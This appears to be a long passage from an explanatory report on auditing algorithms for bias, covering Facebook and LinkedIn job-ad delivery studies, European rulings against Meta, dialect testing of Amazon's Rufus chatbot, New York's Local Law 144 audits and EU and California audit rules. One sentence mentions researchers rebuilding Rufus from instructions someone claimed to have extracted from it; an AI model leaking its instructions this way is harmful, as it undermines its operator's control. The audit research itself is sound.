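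The researchers ran advertisements at the same time, for the same eligible audience, and changed only one thing in each test. In the first test, as they raised the budget from $1 to $50 a day, the share of men among the people reached fell from over 55% to under 45%. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so an employer with a small budget unintentionally reaches more men.

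When budgets were equal, the picture had the most effect on who saw an advertisement. The audience for one about bodybuilding was over 75% male, and the audience for one about cosmetics was over 90% female. When the researchers swapped the two pictures partway through, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women had not changed how often they clicked. The researchers then made some pictures almost entirely transparent, so that users saw a white square. With all US adults eligible, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was still roughly 60% male, compared with roughly 45% for the invisible "female" ones. Users can't react to a picture they can't see, so Facebook's software had very probably classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

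Finally, Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the ads faced the same competition for the same people.

Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people they reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. They could then infer a viewer's race from the location Facebook reported. About 10% of the people reached were outside both sets of areas, so the researchers had to leave them out.

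These tests isolated delivery from targeting. But more men than women have experience in the lumber industry, so Facebook could still have argued that its algorithm was finding qualified people.

### Ruling out qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tests that defence with advertisements for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different shares of women. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but nearly all of Domino's drivers are men. If the platform considers only qualifications, both advertisements should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time.

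| Job | Employers, with women's share of comparable staff | Runs with a significant gap, Facebook | Runs with a significant gap, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (about 14%), Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (18%), a jeweller (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, more women saw the job at the employer that already had more women. The one exception on LinkedIn was barely statistically significant. Nine comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time even if LinkedIn treated both advertisements alike.

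The LinkedIn result is good evidence that any skew there was smaller than Facebook's, but weak evidence that there was none. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location. In the runs for which they give a breakdown, LinkedIn withheld the location for 31% to 44% of views. In one of the driver runs, women made up 49% of the identifiable views for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That gap could easily be chance, but with so few views, only a gap of more than about 6.5 percentage points would have counted as significant.

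Employers can also choose the goal the platform pursues when it delivers an ad. In the first tests, the researchers asked for people likely to apply. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a gap. The employer's choice can therefore make the skew worse without being its only cause.

Imana and colleagues ruled out qualifications as the reason Facebook showed the job ads to different proportions of men and women, but they did not rule out interest. Women may click on Instacart job ads more often than on Domino's ads, and Facebook's software may have predicted this correctly. If US employment law applies to platforms, which is unsettled, that would be a poor legal defence, because the exception the researchers discuss covers only qualifications needed for the job. The study took several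 months and cost nearly $5,000 in advertising.

### From test results to rulings

The campaign group Global Witness used a simpler design in the UK in 2021. It advertised four real vacancies on Facebook and specified only that adults in the UK should see them, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the mechanic's job and 75% for the pilot's, while women made up 95% for the nursery nurse's and 77% for the psychologist's.

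The group later ran similar tests in six countries and took the results to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France (*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives the figures as 90.9% men for jobs such as mechanic and 78.6% women for jobs such as preschool teacher.

This design proves less than Imana and colleagues' because it didn't pair jobs, so Global Witness couldn't tell whether Facebook was responding to qualifications, to interests or to a crude stereotype. Global Witness did avoid one obvious objection by using gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

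On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly by gender. In such cases, complainants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it. The Institute accepted that the tests had established a presumption of discrimination and found that Meta had failed to refute it. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the decision.

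Shifting the burden of proof this way suits outside auditing because an outsider can show that men and women see different job ads, but only Meta has the records that would show why.

On 10 October 2025 the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination by sex in Facebook's job advertising. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can force the company to change its system, but a court might. Meta's US settlement covered only housing. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* reports that a court in Washington, D.C. has since refused to dismiss a discrimination suit over how Meta delivers advertisements. The refusal means the alleged conduct would break local law, but the plaintiffs have not yet proved that it happened.

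### Test accounts and public pages

Auditors can also create test accounts that differ in one respect, have software visit the same pages with each, and record what appears. Datta and colleagues tested Google's advertising this way and found that accounts set to female were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male. The gender setting was the likely cause, but as Imana and colleagues point out, this method could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from that of competition between advertisers. Test accounts also lack a work history and years of clicks, so a platform may treat them differently from any real person's account.

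Most platforms forbid fictitious accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles asked a US court whether doing so would be a crime. The judge concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. A company can still close the accounts or sue the researchers.

Scraping uses a program to copy public pages in bulk. An auditor of a recruitment site could copy the first page of results for thousands of searches and compare how high men and women rank. This collects a lot of data quickly, but it captures only the results shown to the scraper, and a recruiter may see different ones if the site personalises them. The auditor also doesn't know which qualified candidates were left out.

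Some platforms publish records of their advertisements, so auditors don't have to scrape them, but these records leave similar gaps. In 2019, Global Witness looked up one of Facebook's own job advertisements in the company's public ad library. Only 3% of the people who had seen it were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's users in the UK. The group could not tell from this whether Facebook's recruiters had excluded older people or the algorithm had shown the advertisement mostly to younger people.

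### What real users see

Real people can donate their own data. In the EU, anyone can ask a platform for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, remove what they want to keep private, and give the rest to researchers. Some volunteers instead install a browser extension that copies advertisements as pages load. Diakopoulos considers donated data better evidence of people's experience than data from simulated users. However, donated data makes it harder to isolate causes, because the men and women who volunteer differ in many ways besides sex. Volunteers may also not be typical users, and an extension on a computer misses whatever they see in a phone app.

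Platforms can obstruct this method too. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. The company said the tool violated users' privacy.

Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, used a browser extension to study the users as well as the advertising system. They argue that people and algorithms change each other, so an audit should vary what people see and measure how they respond. For a week, they recorded the advertisements that 244 paid participants saw. In the second week, they paired participants at random and swapped the advertisements within each pair. They tracked views and clicks, and asked participants how interesting they found the advertisements and how well represented they felt by them.

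The targeted advertisements performed better, but within a week people had started to get used to the swapped ones. This matters because platforms defend uneven delivery by saying they show people what interests them, as a Facebook spokesperson did in reply to Global Witness in 2021. If people's interests depend partly on what they are shown, some women may ignore mechanics' jobs because they have rarely seen one advertised. Lam and colleagues studied advertisements of all kinds, and only for two weeks, so their results make this plausible for jobs but don't establish it.

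### One question in several dialects

An auditor can test a chatbot by varying how questions are worded. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out five steps: the auditor chooses a chatbot and a way to query it, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, gathers the answers, and compares their quality.

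Rewriting text in another dialect can easily change more than the dialect. One dataset from earlier audits pairs tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. The people who wrote the standard versions often removed swear words, although they had been told to keep nearly all of them. The swearing, rather than the dialect, might therefore explain why a model responded badly to the originals. Harvey and colleagues instead used a tool that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists.

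Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 30 questions in standard English and five other dialects, with four versions of each question in each dialect, ranging from correctly punctuated to full of typos. They typed all 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English.

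Much of the trouble came from leaving out the verb "to be". When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time. Without it ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed 69% of the time, usually by searching for other products. These prompts were apparently variations on only six questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large and Amazon would know what to fix. Because software wrote the dialect versions, the audit shows that Rufus handles certain grammar badly but doesn't measure how often it fails Black or Singaporean customers.

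Typing prompts by hand is slow, so the researchers also built a copy of Rufus from an OpenAI model and a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so they couldn't use it to check whether answers about products were right.

### Working from published documents

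If an agency publishes how its system works, outsiders may be able to reconstruct part of it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how researchers at the University of Buenos Aires did this with a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. The researchers found bias in the database and contamination in the training data. Contamination usually means that the same cases, or near copies of them, appear in both training and test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. In Colombia, the non-profit Fundación Karisma analysed the social classification system Sisbén IV from documents alone.

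This method can reveal a bad target or a faulty test before anyone gets hurt. But it relies on the agency describing its system accurately, and it can't show what officials do with the scores.

### Do outsiders need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. One reason is that outsiders have to search for failures by trial and error. An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows more than a million combinations of answers. An auditor who sent 500 pairs of applications could easily miss a fault that affects only people with both a foreign degree and a career gap, while someone with the code might find it in an afternoon. Deeper access also allows other tests. For instance, an auditor with a chatbot's internal parameters can retrain it slightly and see whether its safeguards survive. Casper and colleagues add that black-box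 results do little to help anyone find the cause of a problem or fix it.

Outsiders can test the product as people use it. Rufus combines a language model with software that looks up products and reviews, so an auditor with full access to the model alone would not have known what customers were told. When Ali and colleagues changed only their ad budget, the skew in who saw their ads came from competition among advertisers, which inspecting Facebook's code could not have revealed. Outsiders also don't need the company's permission to start an audit or publish the results.

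The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Black-box tests were enough to establish that Facebook delivered job ads unevenly, but they are poor evidence that a system has no such problem, partly because its owner can make it look fairer to a tester than it is.

An owner might recognise test accounts or matched applications and treat them more evenly than real ones. It might also fix only the cases that a well-known test covers. An owner that supplies the data can choose records that make the system look fair. Suppose a company selects 50% of men and 35% of women, and an auditor asks for 200 records of each sex. If the company sends 100 accepted and 100 rejected applicants from each group, every record is genuine, but the impact ratio comes out at 1 instead of 0.7.

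Auditors can make this harder by testing without warning, using inputs that look ordinary, drawing the sample themselves, and comparing the results with data from real users. None of these precautions is foolproof, and an outsider who finds no disparity can rarely be sure why.

### Legal routes to data

Some laws give outsiders access that companies would otherwise refuse. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask for publicly accessible data. Researchers at research organisations can also apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator checks their independence and data security before it requests the data from the platform. The research has to concern "systemic risks", which include threats to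 fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination.

The job-advertising studies were limited to advertisements that the researchers had paid for. Through the second route, a researcher could ask Meta for figures on how it delivered thousands of real employers' advertisements to men and women. The platform can object, for example to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to change the request. The law doesn't cover the vendor of the warehouse company's software, which has far too few users.

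Researchers could first request non-public data under Article 40 on 29 October 2025, and the article's early record consists largely of disputes over public data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers also need to check data that companies share willingly. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its US users out of data it had given to researchers.

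Article 40 doesn't cover governments' own systems, so a government can end an audit by refusing access. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to check who is eligible for welfare. The software links records from different databases when they seem to belong to the same person. If it confused a labourer with a car owner who had a similar name, the labourer's family could lose its food ration. Outsiders couldn't use paired tests, because they can't add invented citizens to a government's databases. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Amnesty was denied access, and in 2024 it published its methodology and human rights findings instead.

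Two civil-society organisations in Buenos Aires went to court over a facial recognition system that was supposed to search only for fugitives. Technical experts examined the system on the court's orders and found that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022.

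## What happens when the law requires an audit?

In Buenos Aires, experts examined the facial recognition system only because two organisations had gone to court. A few laws instead require regular audits of a whole class of systems, even if no one has complained. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### Which tools New York covers

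The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines these as tools that predict or classify using methods in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. The warehouse company's rule against applicants who can't work weekends would not need an audit, because a manager wrote it.

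The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies heavily on it, meaning that the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The warehouse company rejects everyone who scores below 70, so its software would be covered. It would not be covered if the company's recruiters read every application and gave the score no more weight than experience. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), points out that two employers using identical models can have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

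An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so these are second-party audits. The law places this duty on employers because, as Wright and colleagues explain, a city can't impose it on software firms based elsewhere.

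The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them how to request a different selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

### Up to 23 ratios and no pass mark

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Black women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a complete audit has 23 ratios. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

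If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can be misleading because few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. In the earlier example of a raised threshold, the impact ratio fell to 0.69 when only 10% of men passed, but the New York method would still give about 0.85.

The law sets no minimum for any of these ratios. The city's own sample audit, of an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The groups can also be small. The 0.33 comes from three of 12 Asian women scoring above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The rule doesn't require the auditor to test whether chance could explain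 a gap.

### Whose applicants the figures describe

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit of such pooled data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data across employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose the warehouse company selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The auditor adds these applicants to 9,800 from other employers, half of them women, for whom the ratio is 0.95. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the warehouse company can post that figure on its website. Pooling different jobs has the same effect, as in the pymetrics data.

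The auditor can use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rule doesn't define. The summary must include the reason for using test data and how the auditor obtained it. The rule doesn't specify what the test data must contain.

### What 116 audits reported

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Some employers had replaced an earlier report with a new one at the same web address, so the old figures survived only if someone had saved a copy.

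At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. The researchers also counted the comparisons by sex, by race and by combined group as separate sets of results, and 23% of these sets had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

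Wright and colleagues found that nearly all ratios in an earlier, smaller collection were above 0.8 (96% of 386, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary). Much of the apparent conflict with the 53% probably comes from what each team counted. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will therefore be flukes in small groups, and the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

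About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what the rest used. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give everyone an equal chance of beating the median, so in large groups the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

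Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical figures. This may be a legitimate result of pooling data from several employers, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they couldn't find the job the tool was used for.

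Companies still made broad claims. In the public version of its audit, which didn't give the number of applicants in each group, one vendor wrote that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, passed a tool even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of the people the tool assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. That may be partly because a company that expects to fail can fix the problem or stop using the tool before anything is published, but readers of the reports can't tell.

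### What the missing data could hide

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The law requires auditors to state how many such people there were and leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For a group with *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the true selection rate must lie in this range:

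s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

If all the unknown applicants belong to the group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected them all and highest when the tool selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. In the table, the men's rate stays at 50%, as it does in the researchers' method.

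| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the law requires | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 65 ÷ 120 = 54.2% | 1.08 |
| Half women, all of them rejected | 45 ÷ 110 = 40.9% | 0.82 |
| Half women, all of them selected | 55 ÷ 110 = 50% | 1.00 |

The published ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.75. If the unknown applicants include the same share of women as the known ones, the true ratio can't be lower than 0.82. For very small groups, the true selection rate could be almost anything. If two of four Native Hawaiian applicants were selected and 100 people were unknown, the group's rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

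If all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could fall below 0.8. If they were distributed like the known applicants, 28% could. These figures are worst cases that the audits don't rule out, not estimates of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Even the 28% figure allows for a tool having rejected every unknown member of a group, which is very unlikely.

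Auditors could easily narrow these ranges, because employers know whom they selected even when they don't know the person's sex. If the tool had selected nine of the 20 applicants of unknown sex, it could have rejected at most 11 women among them, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.81. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish how many applicants of unknown sex were selected, which the law doesn't require.

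### When nobody can tell who is breaking the law

In the first months of New York's law, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so most of these employers had posted neither.

Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" because outsiders, including job applicants, can't tell whether the about 95% of these employers without a public audit report were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply, or may have done an audit and kept the results to itself.

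Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The law's penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. Published results are therefore probably better than average, because employers with bad results have the most to gain from not publishing.

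Enforcement has done little to change this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out Local Law 144 audits itself.

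The city took the 32 companies it reviewed from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits. Its review therefore left out every employer that had published nothing, and the most serious violations are likely to be among those employers.

The city relied on complaints for those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

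The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and get technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the city doesn't plan to look for violations that no one complains about. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

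### Less federal pressure

The law's lack of a pass mark matters more now that federal agencies have become much less likely to act on the published ratios. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact. The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

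An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. It also doesn't change Local Law 144. The city modelled its impact ratio on federal guidelines that the EEOC now wants to rescind, but it wrote the formula into its own rule, so employers would have to publish their ratios even without the guidelines. The order mainly makes a federal investigation less likely, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.6 may now have to pay for a lawyer.

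### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on auditors' judgement. Under Article 37, the large platforms and search engines that must give researchers data must also pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers nearly all their duties under the Act, from handling complaints to assessing risks to society. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result.

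Most of this work has gone to large accounting and consulting firms. In the first round, which platforms published in late 2024, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must then publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

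Few platforms received a clean overall opinion in the first round. One negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that got one detail of its transparency report wrong can receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored a serious danger. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful for judging how serious a platform's failures were.

Platforms must assess and reduce risks including discrimination. The auditor checks whether the platform assessed the risk properly and whether its countermeasures are reasonable and effective. The auditor can test the algorithms, but the Act sets no limit on how unequal the results can be. A platform could therefore get a positive conclusion for a careful assessment of bias in job advertising without anyone publishing how many women saw the ads for mechanics' jobs. Global Witness's tests measured this, and the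 Dutch and French rulings against Meta relied on them.

This approach has an advantage over New York's because the auditor must judge whether the platform has looked for the right risks, and can object if it overlooked one. A New York auditor can calculate all 23 ratios correctly without ever mentioning disability or age. But this approach also relies far more on the judgment of an auditor whom the platform chooses and pays.

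### Vendors that assess themselves

The EU's AI Act will cover the software that New York's law covers, and much else. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Employers have less room to argue that the Act doesn't apply to them, because a system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, no matter how little weight a recruiter gives its score.

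Under the EU AI Act, a vendor must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For instance, the vendor must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, keep technical documentation, and monitor the system after the sale.

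For hiring, credit and benefits systems, the vendor does this assessment itself. Its staff check the documentation and the company's quality management against the Act, sign a declaration that the system conforms, and attach the EU's CE mark. The Act requires an outside examiner, called a notified body, only in some cases. These include certain biometric systems whose vendors haven't fully applied the official standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

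The Act therefore relies on first-party audits for hiring software. This is cheaper and quicker than finding enough qualified outsiders, and the vendor knows the system best. Regulators can demand the documentation later and fine a vendor whose assessment was wrong. But the vendor has an interest in the result, and applicants can't read the assessment because the Act doesn't require the vendor to publish it.

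The assessment also provides little information about any one employer's hiring. The warehouse company would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software and keep its logs, but it wouldn't have to calculate its own impact ratio. The Act requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, to assess the effects on people's rights before they use a high-risk system, but most private employers are exempt.

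These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to hiring software and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well self-assessment finds bias.

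The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. One of them, prEN 18283, is a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. If the European Commission adopts the final version for use under the Act, regulators will presume that a vendor who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. If the standard sets limits on gaps between groups, Europe will have the pass mark that New York lacks. If it instead lets each vendor choose and justify its own limits, the result may look more like Microsoft's internal reviews.

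### California regulates the auditors

California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Journalists and academics who test a system from outside probably don't need to register, because they don't examine those controls.

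Registered auditors can't check their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the system in the past 12 months. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. These disclosures would have helped readers of the New York audits. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which can keep it private.

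The other law, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Companies can pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings. No company has to hire one or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies do have one incentive to get audited, because a court can consider a proper audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

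Neither law sets a limit on bias or requires an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. But those audits concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they wouldn't cover an unfair hiring tool.

Industry groups opposed earlier versions of both California bills. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. They argued that auditors should be certified professionals who must protect trade secrets and face consequences for misconduct. They also argued that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", with no common standards and too few resources.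 The Chamber also objected that a proposed seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to finance. Lawmakers dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency, with advice from working groups.

The complaint about standards is fair, as the random scores in New York show, but it is a weaker argument against requiring audits at all. Firms have little reason to train auditors and develop methods if nobody has to buy audits. The committee listed several California bills that had lost their audit requirements before passing, and found that the state had never enacted an audit requirement for AI. Another bill, AB 1018, would require independent audits of systems used for important decisions about people. In July 2026 it was still waiting for a vote in the state Senate.

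## How do research frameworks and industry practice compare?

Audit laws leave many decisions to companies and the auditors they hire, so it matters how those auditors work. Three studies describe the field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed 438 people at 189 organisations, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, from software to checklists, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with public documents from law firms, consultancies, newsrooms, campaign groups and government agencies.

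Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who led the work on the five-stage internal audit, helped write all three studies, so they are less independent of one another than they look. All three also reflect the view that an audit should have consequences for the company. A consultant who helps clients stay within the law might judge the same evidence more favorably. Only about 45 working auditors answered the survey's detailed questions, which are its most important part.

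### One vendor, three questions

Three groups with inside access examined pymetrics's hiring models and reached different conclusions. The company's own staff tested each new model against the four-fifths rule, using a balanced set of past players of its games, and released only the models that passed. Academics whom pymetrics funded in 2020 tried to get an unfair model through that process and failed, because the checks worked as the company had described. Researchers who later obtained the company's decision records examined whom the models had recommended for each real position. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they tested, possibly because those applicants differed from the past players.

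The first two groups could have made no mistakes and still not anticipated the third result. More access to the code wouldn't have helped them much, because the problem appeared only when real people applied for particular jobs.

### The comparison in outline

The table sets what the frameworks recommend beside what companies and their hired auditors usually do. There are exceptions in both columns.

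| | Research frameworks | Industry practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, the people around it and its effects | One product or process, as the company or contract defines it |
| Methods | Tests combined with interviews, documents and monitoring | Mostly measurements and document checks, with custom-built tools |
| Who chooses the criteria | The law, the company's principles or the auditor, depending on the framework | The company, unless a law does |
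| Who pays | Often left open | The audited company, or sometimes its funder |
| Who sees the report | Management or the public, depending on the framework | The client, unless a law or contract requires publication |
| Who must act | Usually the company, at its own discretion | The company, at its own discretion |

Research frameworks differ from industry practice most in scope, covering far more than companies usually examine. The two differ least in who must act on the findings, because most frameworks also let the company decide what to do about them.

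### Scope

The frameworks are more convincing on scope, as the pymetrics results illustrate. In the survey, more than three-quarters of auditors said they checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but only about half said they checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. About 74% said they assessed real-world outcomes, but auditors have published too few reports for anyone to confirm this.

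Academics don't follow the frameworks closely either, so the divide is more between what researchers propose and what almost everyone does than between universities and companies. Only about 15 of the 341 studies were what Birhane and colleagues call ecosystem audits, which examine the communities and institutions around a system as well as the software. In one of these, researchers held workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child-welfare algorithms. Most other audits tested a product, a model or a dataset.

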